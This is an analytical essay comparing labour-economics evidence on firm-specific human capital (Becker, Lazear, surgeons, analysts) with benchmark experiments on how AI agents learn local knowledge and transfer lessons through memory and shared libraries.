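A bookkeeper who leaves one hospital for another has to learn a new filing system, but she already knows how insurers reject claims and how long they take to pay. If she moves to a construction firm instead, she can't use that knowledge. A study that records only whether people changed employer puts both moves in the same category.

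*How general is human capital?* compared occupations by the tasks they involve. Workers who changed occupation tended to choose one with similar tasks, and the more experienced they were, the more similar the new tasks were. Skill at particular kinds of task accounted for up to 52% of overall wage growth, and skills were more portable than earlier research had suggested.

These results don't prove that almost nothing is local to a firm. Years with an employer, in an industry and in an occupation overlap heavily, so the estimates depend on the minority of people who change one without the others. Some industries also pay better, and people with more experience may have had more time to get into them. Still, if the results are roughly right, an agent's lessons about hospital billing could be very useful to other hospitals and of little use to a construction firm. Averaging the benefit over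 a mixed group of companies would hide that difference.

### When only the mix is unusual

Edward Lazear, another labor economist, doubted that specific training could explain large wage effects in the way Becker described. In the working-paper version of his argument, Lazear (2003) noted that it is hard to think of convincing examples of firm-specific knowledge that would affect earnings so much for so long. The location of the live invoice table is specific to one firm, but a replacement could learn it in a morning.

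Lazear's alternative, the skill-weights approach (*Firm-Specific Human Capital*, 2009), treats every skill as general. Many firms want workers trained in computer programming, economics or accounting, but perhaps only one wants workers trained in all three, so the combination is specific to that firm.

A version with two skills and invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a worker's productivity is

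λ × programming + (1 − λ) × accounting

where λ is the weight a firm gives to programming. At a firm with λ = 0.8, a worker sensibly spends most of her training time on programming and improves by 8 points there and by 2 in accounting.

| Firm | Weight on programming (λ) | Value of the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Current employer | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| A firm with balanced needs | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| A firm that mostly needs accounting | 0.2 | 3.2 |

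If she moves to the accounting firm, she loses 3.6 of the 6.8 points, more than half, although both skills are in wide demand. In Becker's terms, much of her training was specific to her first employer. She can expect to lose less with hundreds of employers nearby than with three, because she is more likely to find one with similar needs. Employers also have a reason to pay for training that looks general, because few other firms would value the same combination of skills as highly. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited (2002)* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, in which the chance to provide specific training makes general training worth paying for too.

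*Firm Heterogeneity in Skill Returns* provides some evidence for the premise. Using data on the cognitive ability of the Swedish population, it finds that the return to skill varies considerably from firm to firm and that more able workers end up at firms where the return is higher. But these findings concern how much firms value ability in general, so they are weaker evidence about unusual combinations of skills.

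This kind of specificity may matter much less for agents than for people. Lazear's worker has a lopsided set of skills because her time is limited and she spends it on what her employer needs. Copies of an agent can divide the learning between them. One could learn programming at a software company, another accounting at a bank, and a third could use the lessons from both at a firm that needs an unusual mix of the two. This would work only if the third copy could find the relevant lessons and ignore the rest. If it could, much of the skill that ties people to one employer would be transferable for agents.

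### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Heart surgery offers a more direct measure of performance than wages do, because researchers can check whether the patient survived. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, studied coronary bypass operations, in which a surgeon uses a piece of vein or artery to carry blood around a blockage. Their data covered more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. Most of the surgeons were contractors, and in an average quarter about 30% of them operated at more than one hospital. They could therefore compare one surgeon's results in different places at about the same time, whereas in studies of people who change jobs, the worker is always older and more experienced after the move.

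They estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital from the patient's condition, the recent records of the surgeon and the hospital, and the number of operations the surgeon had done in the previous quarter. They counted operations at the same hospital separately from operations elsewhere. The typical predicted risk was 1.8%. An increase of one standard deviation in operations at the same hospital, about 18 operations, was associated with a risk 0.33 percentage points lower. An increase of one standard deviation in operations at other hospitals, 10 operations, was associated with a risk 0.01 points lower, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

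The estimated effect of practice at other hospitals is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a benefit per operation almost as large as the local one to a similar amount of harm. Huckman and Pisano also tested the difference between the two effects directly and found it significant at the 3% level. This is reasonable evidence that local practice helped more, but it doesn't show that outside practice was useless.

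In the terms used for agents, the effect of operations elsewhere is closer to a pooling increment than to a transfer gain, because the analysis holds the surgeon's recent practice at the same hospital fixed. The analysis also covers only recent practice. These surgeons typically had up to seven years of training after medical school, and they took all of it with them to every hospital. The study therefore shows that what an expert gains from a few more weeks of practice is local, not that surgical skill as a whole is.

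Practice at one hospital may help so little at another because the surgeon travels, while the anesthesiologist, nurses and technicians usually work for one hospital. Teams that know each other well can operate with very little talking. Another possibility is that a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business can insist on its best nurses. To separate these explanations, Huckman and Pisano controlled for the surgeon's share of all the hospital's bypass operations, a rough measure of influence. The benefit of 18 more local operations fell from 0.33 to 0.26 points, so influence seemed to explain some of the benefit and familiarity the rest. But the difference between local and outside practice was then significant only at the 13% level.

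They could not tell whether the important thing was particular colleagues, the structure of the team or the hospital's routines. They also could not tell whether surgeons and teams had learned to work together or had suited each other from the start. They estimated that if every surgeon who split their time had done all their operations at their main hospital, Pennsylvania would have had about 12 fewer deaths a year, out of 598. This assumes that the surgeons and the hospitals were otherwise equally good.

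A later version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), presents the question as one about freelancers. Freelancers are a good comparison for AI agents because a vendor can deploy the same model for many clients at once and, like people who hire freelancers, may assume it will perform about the same everywhere.

### Analysts who move, alone or with their teams

*Can They Take it With Them?* (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004) followed security analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. These analysts study companies and advise investors on whether to buy their shares. Stars who changed employer did worse immediately and were still doing worse at least five years later, even though the work looks portable, since an analyst who changes banks can still follow the same companies.

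The size of the drop depended on the move. According to the later journal version of *Can They Take It With Them?*, analysts who moved alone, or to a firm with weaker capabilities, lost the most. Those who moved between firms with equivalent capabilities did worse for two years. Those who went to a better firm, or took teammates with them, had no significant short-term or long-term decline.

The analysts who kept their teammates also changed banks, so they should have declined too if only the bank's routines and systems mattered. Their results suggest that part of a star's performance depends on a few people who know how to work together. The moves to better firms are harder to interpret, because those analysts may have lost just as much of what they knew about the old bank, and better support at the new one may have made up for it.

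Selection may also explain part of this pattern. People become stars after a run of good results, some of which is luck, so their results would probably slip somewhat even if they didn't move. Luck alone would not explain why the decline depended on the type of move, but banks presumably don't hire whole teams at random, and the teams they hired may have been unusually strong.

Some people depend much less on their employer. The MIT Sloan Management Review article *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* suggests hair stylists, massage therapists and restaurant chefs as examples, since they can take both their expertise and their customers with them. Because occupations differ in this way, it is unwise to apply a percentage from bypass surgery, or from the whole labor market, to an agent that answers questions about a database.

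### What carries over to agents

The wage estimates of 7% to 28% don't measure how much of a worker's knowledge is local. If Becker was right, employers keep part of the return to specific training, so wages understate that return. Wages can also overstate it, because some firms may pay less at first and more later to encourage effort. Wages then rise with seniority even if nobody learns anything. Researchers don't need wages to study an agent, because they can measure its work directly.

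People who change employer may differ in ability from those who stay, or may have had more reason to leave. Researchers can also avoid this problem with agents, by putting copies of the same agent to work at two companies. Among people, the surgeons came closest to this, but they may have sent certain patients to certain hospitals.

The evidence about colleagues applies only partly to AI agents. Some of a surgeon's advantage at a familiar hospital may come from what the nurses know about the surgeon, and an agent's notes would not contain the equivalent. A finance manager who has learned how to phrase requests to an agent helps it do better, but sharing the agent's memory with other companies would not give them the manager's skill. However, a vendor can move twenty copies of an agent to a new client with all their notes and tools. This resembles an analyst who brings the team along, except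 that the people who worked with the agents at the old client stay behind.

Becker's prediction about who pays for training does not carry over well to AI agents. It depends on nobody being able to use a skill without the person who has it. He contrasted skills with inventions, which competitors can copy freely unless patents or secrecy protect them. An agent's saved lessons are more like inventions, because copies can be in use in a thousand places the next day. The agent also can't pay for its general training by accepting lower wages. A client might pay for the slow first month while the vendor gets lessons it can use everywhere, or the vendor might offer a discount in exchange for those lessons. Either way, a general lesson could spread far faster than it does when people change jobs.

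The biggest difference between a person and a model is probably what each knows at the start. To use invented numbers, suppose a new bookkeeper improves by 40 points in her first year, 30 from general skill and 10 from learning how this company works. A quarter of her learning is local. If a model starts the same job with 25 of those 30 general points from training, it improves by only 15 points, and 10 of them, or two thirds, are local. Both learn the same amount about the company, but the local share is larger for the model because it had less general skill left to learn.

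If this is right, the studies of people probably understate the local share for agents, since a model may already know much of what people learn on the job about an industry, an occupation or a kind of task. But some trade knowledge has never been published, and models don't always follow the advice they know. In jobs where these gaps are large, an agent still has a lot to learn that would be useful elsewhere.

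## Experiments on agents that stay in one setting

To measure the local gain, researchers give an agent a series of tasks in one setting, then repeat the series, this time wiping its memory after every task. Nobody could run this comparison on a human bookkeeper, who can't repeat the same year without her memory.

### Six kinds of work with something hidden

Continual Learning Bench applies this method to 301 tasks in six domains. Asawa and colleagues included a domain only if it met three conditions. Agents had to start well below the best possible score because they lacked knowledge that training could not have given them. The tasks had to share hidden structure, such as the layout of a database or the habits of a poker opponent. And working on early tasks had to reveal something useful for later ones. Two or three experts in each field also checked that the work was realistic. Most existing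 benchmarks would fail these conditions because their problems are independent. In a talk about the benchmark, Asawa gave the example of a mathematics contest, where solving the first problem probably won't make anyone much better at the second.

They tested 12 systems, each of which combined a model with a way of keeping experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its full history kept in its input, had the highest average gain, at 25.4% of its headroom, or room for improvement. The public leaderboard from Asawa and colleagues lists 24.1%. The gain varied widely between domains. The last column of this table breaks down the 25.4% using the scores published for each domain.

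| Domain | Tasks | What an agent can discover | Share of headroom captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 12 | How demand for each kind of furniture grows in each city | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 | How the tables are organized and what the codes mean | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels are in use, including ones that are silent now | 24% |
| Bug fixing | 19 | Where the main code and the tests are in two repositories | 23% |
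| Disease studies | 20 | Which traits predict survival across differently designed studies | 7% |
| Poker | 120 | How each opponent plays | 3% |

The gains in the last two rows are too small and noisy to distinguish from zero. In poker, five of the 12 systems did worse with their history than without it. A score of 100% was also unachievable in some domains. On the database, a system would have to answer every question correctly, including the first, without looking at the data.

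Current agents can therefore learn some of this hidden structure, but they miss a lot of it. This doesn't show how common such structure is in ordinary work.

### Forty questions about one database

The database domain is the closest to the billing job described earlier. The database contains 150,000 Amazon products and their reviews, divided equally among office products, electronics and musical instruments. The designers disguised the column names, so that `vrf`, for example, marks a verified purchase. They also made the three product groups store prices differently and have different tables, and they added columns that look useful but aren't, such as an out-of-date average rating that covers only 30% of office products.

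For each question, an agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used. One question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that already knows that electronics reviews are in `g2_reviews`, and that `vrf` is 1 for a verified purchase, needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent that doesn't know this might need three and score 0.80.

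History did more than save a couple of queries, though. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best on the database. Running Sonnet 4.6, it scored 22.1 out of 40 with its history and 8.2 without, a gain of about 0.35 per question. Saving two queries adds only 0.13. Much of the rest probably came from questions that the agent failed without its history. Asawa and colleagues saw such failures with plain Sonnet 4.6, whose scores on the database often fell to zero when it had no memory of earlier questions.

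The migration comes after question 20. An agent that then uses a table name that no longer exists gets an error, so it can tell that something has changed. Other changes are harder to notice. Electronics gets a new column, `prc_v2`, with updated prices, but the old price column remains, so a query that used it before the migration still runs and returns a believable but outdated number. The designers also blank out 30% of the old dates for reviews of musical instruments, and a query that relies on those dates misses the affected reviews without an error.

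According to Asawa and colleagues, the agent has to detect the migration by itself. In the talk, however, Asawa said that they tell the model about it, and that the model also finds out when its answers are wrong. Systems still commonly failed by forming wrong beliefs early and keeping them despite this feedback. In a real company, an agent might get neither the announcement nor the feedback, and its outdated prices could stay in reports for months. The published totals combine the questions before and after the migration, so we can't tell from them how many points the systems lost because of stale knowledge.

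Staleness also affects the case for pooling. If twenty copies of an agent share one note about the price column, the migration makes all twenty wrong at once, but the first copy to notice can correct the other nineteen.

### Keeping everything or keeping notes

The simplest way to keep experience is to leave the whole history in the text the model reads, and this did surprisingly well against systems designed to manage memory. With GPT-5.4, plain history captured 20.1% of headroom, compared with 7.8% for a notepad that the model rewrote as it worked. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons and updates it after each task, captured 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run as plain history.

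Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, captured 20.2%, as much as plain history. On the database, it gained 12.9 points, compared with 8.3 for plain history. Among the systems using Sonnet 4.6, plain history had a higher average gain than the notepad, but the notepad gained more in sales forecasting. So the results show only that some popular ways of managing memory work worse than plain history.

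Asawa suggested that an agent may become too confident in conclusions it has written down, which makes them harder to revise when new evidence arrives. Another possible reason is that whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter later. These sequences were also short enough for plain history to work well. Over months of work, the history would grow longer than a model can read at once, and the system would need a way to choose what to drop.

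The agents also misused what they remembered. One agent forecasting furniture sales decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it predicted flat sales for the next five years. When its next score was slightly lower, it switched to predicting growth of about 16% a year. Both times it reacted to the latest score and ignored the longer record.

Another agent had useful knowledge from earlier studies but wrongly treated it as local to them. The agent was estimating survival for 36 groups of patients, using a series of studies that each recorded different traits. The current study lacked the relevant traits for 28 of the groups, but earlier studies had recorded some of them. The agent decided that those groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimates.

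### Reusing facts and checking work

The benchmark covered only systems that keep experience as text. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested training on the job, in the experiment with Qwen3.5-9B described earlier. They used five random task orders in each setting, and the agent made 16 scored attempts at every task. In the last two columns below, the agent kept records of successful attempts until it ran out of space for them.

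| Setting | Tasks | No learning | Reinforcement learning only | Retained attempts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 22 | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| App suite | 21 | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Simulated laboratory | 22 | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 44 | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average of the four | | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

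Retained attempts helped much more than reinforcement learning in three of the settings and about as much on the database. It is less certain that using both is better than using retained attempts alone. The combination averaged 2.2 points higher, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 on the two averages, but it did worse on the app suite. Reinforcement learning raised the average under all four rules that Mirtaheri and colleagues tried for choosing which attempts to keep, which is better evidence for combining the two.

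In the code repository, the agent improved a lot with little experience. Under one of these rules, which also kept failed attempts, the agent filled its space after about four tasks and did the rest with records of only about three earlier tasks. It still solved 35.6%, compared with 13.4% without learning. This resembles the refund example, where the first few local observations removed most of the error. But an agent can't learn much about a large codebase from three tasks. The records also show how to get from a bug report to a submitted fix, and agents that had them ran out of turns much less often. Some of the gain may come from learning to finish on time, which would be useful in any repository.

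Mirtaheri and colleagues counted particular actions to find out what had changed, and found that agents with retained attempts read less app documentation, searched the code less and looked around the laboratory less. One laboratory task was to measure a substance's temperature and put the substance in the right box. In one attempt, the agent without learning kept surveying the same room and used up its 30 turns. An agent with retained attempts finished in 12. It was probably reusing facts about the setting instead of finding them again.

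Adding reinforcement learning kept these lookups low but made the agents check their own work more. They more often ran the same test before and after a change in the code repository, and more often read the data back after changing it on the app suite. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. In one attempt, an agent with only retained attempts asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted without checking. An agent that also had reinforcement learning asked for the correct share, $29.75, and verified the requests before submitting. It passed in all 16 of its attempts, while the agent without reinforcement learning passed in 10.

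Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that their traces don't establish what caused the agents' higher scores. One possible inference is that the agents learned both local facts that saved them lookups and a habit of checking that would transfer to other jobs.

One reason for doubt is that some of this checking was an old habit. In both the laboratory and the database settings, retained attempts had weakened the habit, and reinforcement learning partly restored it. A vendor would gain little by sharing it with copies that had never lost it.

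More checking also doesn't always produce better answers. On one database question, an agent with both kinds of learning ran a query before submitting in all 16 attempts but passed only 2. Another agent, trained by a different method, passed 6 times without running any queries. Some checks may also be local, since an agent has to know which test to run. To show that the habit of checking transfers, researchers have to move the trained agent to another setting, which Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried on a small scale.

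Local facts and general habits did not separate cleanly into text and weights in these experiments, which complicates pooling. Mirtaheri and colleagues took agents that had finished learning, removed either their retained text or their trained weights, and tested them again on the same tasks. In the code repository, one agent solved 43.8% of tasks with both, 32.1% with only the trained weights and 23.6% with only the text. On the app suite, the text alone preserved most of the performance, while the trained weights alone did worse than the original model. The agents had seen these tasks before, so the weights may have stored some of the solutions, which would make part of what they learned through training extremely local.

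### Writing the local facts down

Coding is one of the easier kinds of work to study in this way, because public repositories have long records of bugs and fixes. SWE-Bench-CL (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) takes issues from an existing coding benchmark and arranges them by repository in the order they arose, so an agent can learn a codebase as it works. But the benchmark scores each fix only as a pass or a fail, a measure that Asawa and colleagues consider too saturated to show much learning. In their own coding domain, they instead scored systems by the number of steps they took, and four of the 12 did worse with their history than without it.

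Many developers write down in advance what an agent should know, in a file usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a long-term memory for the agent. They record things like the project's architecture, test commands and coding conventions, so developers don't have to explain them every time. If local facts are what an agent lacks, a good file should make it more successful from the first day.

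Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested this with four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python repositories and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar ones whose developers had written such a file. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agent-generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on the well-known repositories and 2 points on the others, which could also be due to chance, but they reliably raised the cost of each task, by 20% and 23% respectively.

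The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code. However, overviews of the repository didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner, presumably because they could already find them by searching. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to specific instructions that the repository doesn't already contain.

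Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment with 17 tasks from three Python repositories. Claude Code solved 53.3% without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculated that it would have missed a 30-point improvement almost half the time.

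The individual failures are more informative. Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests and found none that could be explained by a missing fact about the repository. In one, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure instead. In another, the agent found the relevant rule in the code but applied it incorrectly. These agents lacked skill at the task, which a file of local facts could not supply.

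One local fact did save an agent work. The file for one repository contained a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it. It also finished about 23% sooner with the file, but was not measurably more successful. This result is exploratory and comes from a handful of tasks in one repository, and Codex showed no such saving in time.

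### Facts nobody thinks to check

In the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, experience more than doubled the success rate in one repository, while instruction files containing local facts made little difference in the other studies. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Mirtaheri and colleagues used a small model that often ran out of turns, so saving a few lookups could turn a failure into a success. The instruction files went mostly to stronger agents, which could spend turns searching for what they needed. A record of past attempts also contains much more than facts, including worked examples of similar tasks.

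How much a shared fact helps probably also depends on the kind of fact. An agent that needs the tests can easily search for them, so hearing where they are from another copy saves it a few steps. It is much less likely to discover that electronics prices are in cents, or that a column stopped being current last week, because it has no reason to check. These facts can change its answer. A company with twenty copies of an agent would probably benefit more from giving them a short list of facts like these than from giving them a complete description of the codebase.

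Neither group of experiments is close to a random sample of ordinary work. Continual Learning Bench probably exaggerates the importance of local knowledge, because its designers chose the domains and disguised the database to require it. The tests of instruction files probably understate it, because they used public code in a very common language, and the models may already have known many of the conventions. For their new tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues also had an AI agent rewrite each bug report as a detailed specification, because many of the originals were too vague to grade solutions against. That was reasonable, but it removed the need to work out what a vague request means, which employees often do with local knowledge.

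Passing a test is also a narrow measure of success. A team would send back a fix that passed every test but broke a naming convention or used the wrong package manager. Better evidence would come from rerunning every request that a few organizations made to their agents over several months, in the original order, with and without memory. The people who made the requests would need to judge the results.

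## Experiments that move lessons between settings

Researchers measure the transfer gain by giving an agent in one setting lessons from another. So far they have found small gains, mostly between about two and six percentage points.

### One pool for six kinds of coding

Kim and colleagues used six benchmarks that have little in common except that an agent writes code. LiveCodeBench and Aider Polyglot contain short, self-contained programming problems. SWE-bench Verified contains real bug reports from public repositories, and Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks. In ReplicationBench, the agent tries to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, and in MLGym-Bench, it works on machine-learning research tasks.

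An agent running GPT-5-mini first attempted the tasks without any memory. The same model then judged whether each attempt had succeeded and wrote it up in several forms. A *trajectory* is the raw log of commands and their output. A *workflow* keeps a goal and the commands that look reusable. A *summary* describes the task and explains in a paragraph why the attempt worked or didn't. An *insight* is a short piece of advice with a title, and the model was not allowed to mention specific files in it.

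For each test, Kim and colleagues pooled the memories from every benchmark except the one under test. The agent received three memories per task and read them once, at the start. To choose them, the system usually had the model write a short plan for the new task and picked the three memories closest to it in meaning. (For raw logs, it compared the task descriptions instead.)

| What the agent received | Average over six benchmarks | Terminal-Bench 2 |
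|---|---|---|
| No memories | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| Trajectories | 53.4% | 27.0% |
| Workflows | 53.8% | 34.8% |
| Summaries | 54.6% | 37.1% |
| Insights | 56.0% | 36.0% |

A task counts as solved here if at least one of three attempts succeeded. With insights, two other models also showed transfer gains, DeepSeek V3.2 from 54.2% to 56.8% and Qwen3-Coder from 48.3% to 50.1%.

On Terminal-Bench 2, raw logs hurt performance more than they helped. On SWE-bench Verified, raw logs and insights both scored 77%, and on the two benchmarks of short problems, raw logs scored one or two points higher.

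### Mostly working habits

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 classify what the memories contributed on tasks that the agent failed without memory but solved with insights. Algorithms carried over from other tasks accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. Most of the rest came from ways of working, such as making small edits and running them immediately, writing a quick test when no official one is available, and reading an interface before changing the code behind it.

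In one case the agent had to fix a fault in Django, a framework for building websites. Without memory, it added an error message in one file and failed. With memory, it had an insight from LiveCodeBench about checking small fixes with a quick, self-contained test. It edited a different file and passed. The insight didn't mention Django, so it is hard to see how it could have led the agent to the right file. The agent might have found that file on another attempt without memory. Counting the tasks that the agent passed only with memory can't show whether the memory helped or the agent got lucky. GPT-5 had only the written record to judge by, in which the agent often names the memory it is using.

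Some of these habits are also less general than they look. One category is following the benchmark's rules for submitting an answer, such as printing the right completion phrase. Kim and colleagues ran all six benchmarks with the same agent software, so a lesson about submitting answers could help on all of them and still be useless to an agent running in different software.

GPT-5-mini had probably learned much of this advice in training, so the insights may have worked mainly as reminders. A model that already tests its work would gain less from this pool.

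### How borrowed lessons do harm

Kim and colleagues also looked at tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, and named three causes. In *domain-mismatched anchoring*, the agent uses a memory that looks relevant but comes from a task with a different structure, and adopts assumptions that don't hold. In *false validation confidence*, advice about checking leads the agent to run superficial checks of its own and trust them over the task's formal requirements. In *misapplied best-practice transfer*, the agent follows a routine that worked elsewhere even when it conflicts with the task's requirements.

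In one failure, the agent was given a simple C++ exercise. It had to complete two files so that they converted an age in seconds into years on each planet. The system retrieved a workflow from a task in R, another programming language, that created a single new source file using a shell command that writes a whole block of text into a file. The agent noted that this pattern had been successful and used it for the C++ files. But those files already existed, and the command overwrote their contents. The agent had not checked how the original files organized the code or what namespaces they used (the labels under which other code finds a function), and its solution failed.

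The shell command works equally well for both languages. But the workflow also depended on the file containing nothing worth keeping, and that unstated condition didn't carry over. An agent writing down a lesson in one setting has little reason to record a condition that always holds there.

General advice can go wrong too. Another agent had to improve a maze-solving program and deliver five trained versions of it. It had the insight that it should check for the necessary data and model files before starting an expensive experiment. The agent used this as a reason to do a short trial run instead of the full training, and failed.

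### How strong the result is

Kim and colleagues randomly sampled 100 tasks from each benchmark that had more than 100. Their percentages are consistent with a total of 491 tasks: 100 from each of three benchmarks, 89 from Terminal-Bench 2, 90 from ReplicationBench and 12 from MLGym-Bench. If that total is right, insights raised the number of solved tasks from 257 to 275. The reported gain of 8.3 percentage points on MLGym-Bench is one task, and the fall on Terminal-Bench 2 with raw logs is four tasks.

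The published totals don't show how many tasks changed in each direction, so we can't tell from them whether the gain of 18 tasks was luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation if the insights turned 38 failures into successes and 20 successes into failures, but a fairly plausible one if those numbers were 68 and 50.

Success rose less, from 43.5% to 45.4%, when every attempt counted separately, which is closer to what a user who asks once would see. More than half of this increase came from ReplicationBench, where the success rate rose from 5.9% to 11.9%. On the other five benchmarks together, insights added about one percentage point. The two other models gained between one and two points by this measure, which is somewhat reassuring, although all three models worked on the same tasks.

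These experiments also moved lessons between kinds of coding task, whereas a vendor would want to move them between companies. Two companies' billing systems are much more alike than a programming contest and an astrophysics paper, so lessons might transfer better between them. The lessons might also do more harm. If the second company's code looks just like the first's, an agent has little reason to doubt a rule about storing prices in cents, even if it is wrong there. Benchmarks this different provide little evidence on either point.

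On three of the benchmarks, average success rose from 58.4% to 60.1% with ReasoningBank, a system that used only lessons from the benchmark under test, and to 63.0% with insights from the other benchmarks. This is weak evidence that outside experience would help more than local experience for an agent that spends a month in one codebase. The problems in a benchmark like LiveCodeBench are unrelated, so there is almost nothing local to learn. ReasoningBank also had 97 memories to choose from, compared with 431 in the shared pool.

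### Moving a whole agent

The four environments that Mirtaheri and colleagues used had local structure to learn. Agents learned in one environment through both the retained text of their attempts and reinforcement learning. The researchers then tested them in the other three without further learning. They also tested the retained text with the original weights, and the trained adapter without the text.

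Retained text from each of the other three environments raised success in the code repository. On the app suite, text from each of the other environments lowered success. The complete agents showed the same pattern. The adapters alone sometimes helped and sometimes did not.

The retained text consisted of full records of past attempts, so transcripts of an agent measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory helped another agent fix bugs. The facts about the laboratory can't have helped, but the transcripts may have helped the second agent finish before it ran out of turns. On the app suite, the original model already solved more than half the tasks by reading the documentation, and examples from elsewhere may have distracted it. Mirtaheri and colleagues did not identify the cause in either case.

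They used a single task order and trained one agent for each combination of source environment and rule for keeping attempts. The original model solved 30.8% of the database tasks the first time it was tested and 26.8% the second, so a transfer gain of a few points in that environment could be noise. The agreement across three source environments is better evidence than any single score.

Reinforcement learning had made these agents check their work more. If that were a general habit stored in the weights, the adapters should have helped fairly consistently in other environments, but their results were mixed. The experiment therefore gives no clear support to the idea that training on the job produces a portable habit of checking. It doesn't rule the idea out either, since an adapter could contain a good habit along with local solutions that do harm elsewhere.

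Training on games has led to similar problems. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one game and tested them on others. Training on the game under test helped most, and gains on other games were limited. Training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling through, made a model worse at the number puzzle 2048. The paper also tested transfer between kinds of single-step task. In the worst of these cases, a model had learned a default strategy that worked on the first kind of task but was wrong on the second. Transfer could also be stronger in one direction than the other, which a single figure for how well two settings share lessons would hide. Training on logic raised scores on cognition tasks by 11.0 points, while training on cognition raised logic scores by only 5.8.

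### Libraries that many agents can use

In *Agent KB*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a shared library of lessons and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching, reading documents and using tools. The lessons used for GAIA came from four other collections of tasks, with about 7,500 tasks in total. A language model rewrote the logs of past attempts as short entries that described a type of problem and a way to solve it.

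The agent first answers a question without help. Two helper agents then study its attempt. One retrieves general plans from the library, and the other looks for specific mistakes and retrieves advice about them. Neither is told whether the answer was right. The agent then tries again with their feedback.

With GPT-4.1, the library raised the score on 165 questions from 55.2% to 61.2%. The system corrected 25 wrong answers and introduced 15 new mistakes. If the library had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 15% of the time. The results for Claude 3.7 were similar, with 22 answers corrected and 11 mistakes introduced. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug reports, five models gained between 2.3 and 8.7 points with a limit of 50 steps.

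The agent without the library made only one attempt, so part of the improvement may come from the second try. Tang and colleagues tested a version that retrieved nothing from the library, and it scored 57.6%, answering four more questions correctly than the original agent. The library's lessons would then account for the other six of the ten extra questions.

*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own library and access to a shared one. Before a lesson enters the shared library, the system removes the original task, the answer and the full log, and merges the lesson with close matches from other agents. For a new task, it retrieves a small group of linked lessons from the shared library, combines them with the agent's own and ranks them.

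The ranking includes a form of partial pooling. Suppose an agent has used a lesson on n tasks with a total score of z, and other agents' tasks have scored s on average when they had the same lesson. The system estimates the lesson's value as

(z + κs) / (n + κ)

where κ is the number of the agent's own uses that the other agents' record is worth. In one of the tests κ was 2. If a lesson has an 80% success rate elsewhere but the agent has failed both times it used it, the estimate is (0 + 1.6) / 4, or 0.4. After eight failures it is 0.16. Local evidence gradually takes over, just as it did for refund delays. But the system uses the same κ for every lesson, while the statistical theory recommends giving other agents' records more weight for lessons that vary little between settings. The score also records whether the task succeeded, so a useless lesson looks good if agents mostly happen to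 use it on easy tasks.

On GAIA's 301 test questions, *XferAgent* provides all three kinds of gain for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Experience available | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 48.2% |
| The agent's own | 141 | 46.8% |
| Other agents' | 153 | 50.8% |
| Both | 157 | 52.2% |

The agent's own experience alone lowered its score by four questions, while other agents' experience alone raised it by eight. Adding the shared library to the agent's own experience raised the score by 16 questions. Li, Bai and colleagues concluded that local experience contributed more than shared experience. That conclusion conflicts with their figures, since removing the shared library lowered the score by 5.3 percentage points and removing the agent's own experience lowered it by 1.3.

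But this result doesn't show that pooling usually adds more than local learning. GAIA's questions are largely unrelated, and each of the three agents had built its library from questions of one difficulty level, so none had the kind of local knowledge an agent gains in a workplace. With so little to learn locally, it isn't surprising that a larger and more varied library was more useful.

The differences are also not much larger than random variation. In a smaller test on 45 questions, Li, Bai and colleagues changed two settings that turned out to have no effect on which lessons the agent received, yet the number of correct answers varied between 21 and 26. A difference of four or eight questions in 301 could therefore easily be chance, while a difference of 16 is harder to attribute to chance.

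Compared with no memory, the system scored 2.0 points higher on GAIA with a different model and 4.0 points higher on household tasks in a text simulation, and it completed two more of 60 coding tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, all five rival memory systems, including a version of Agent KB, did worse than no memory.

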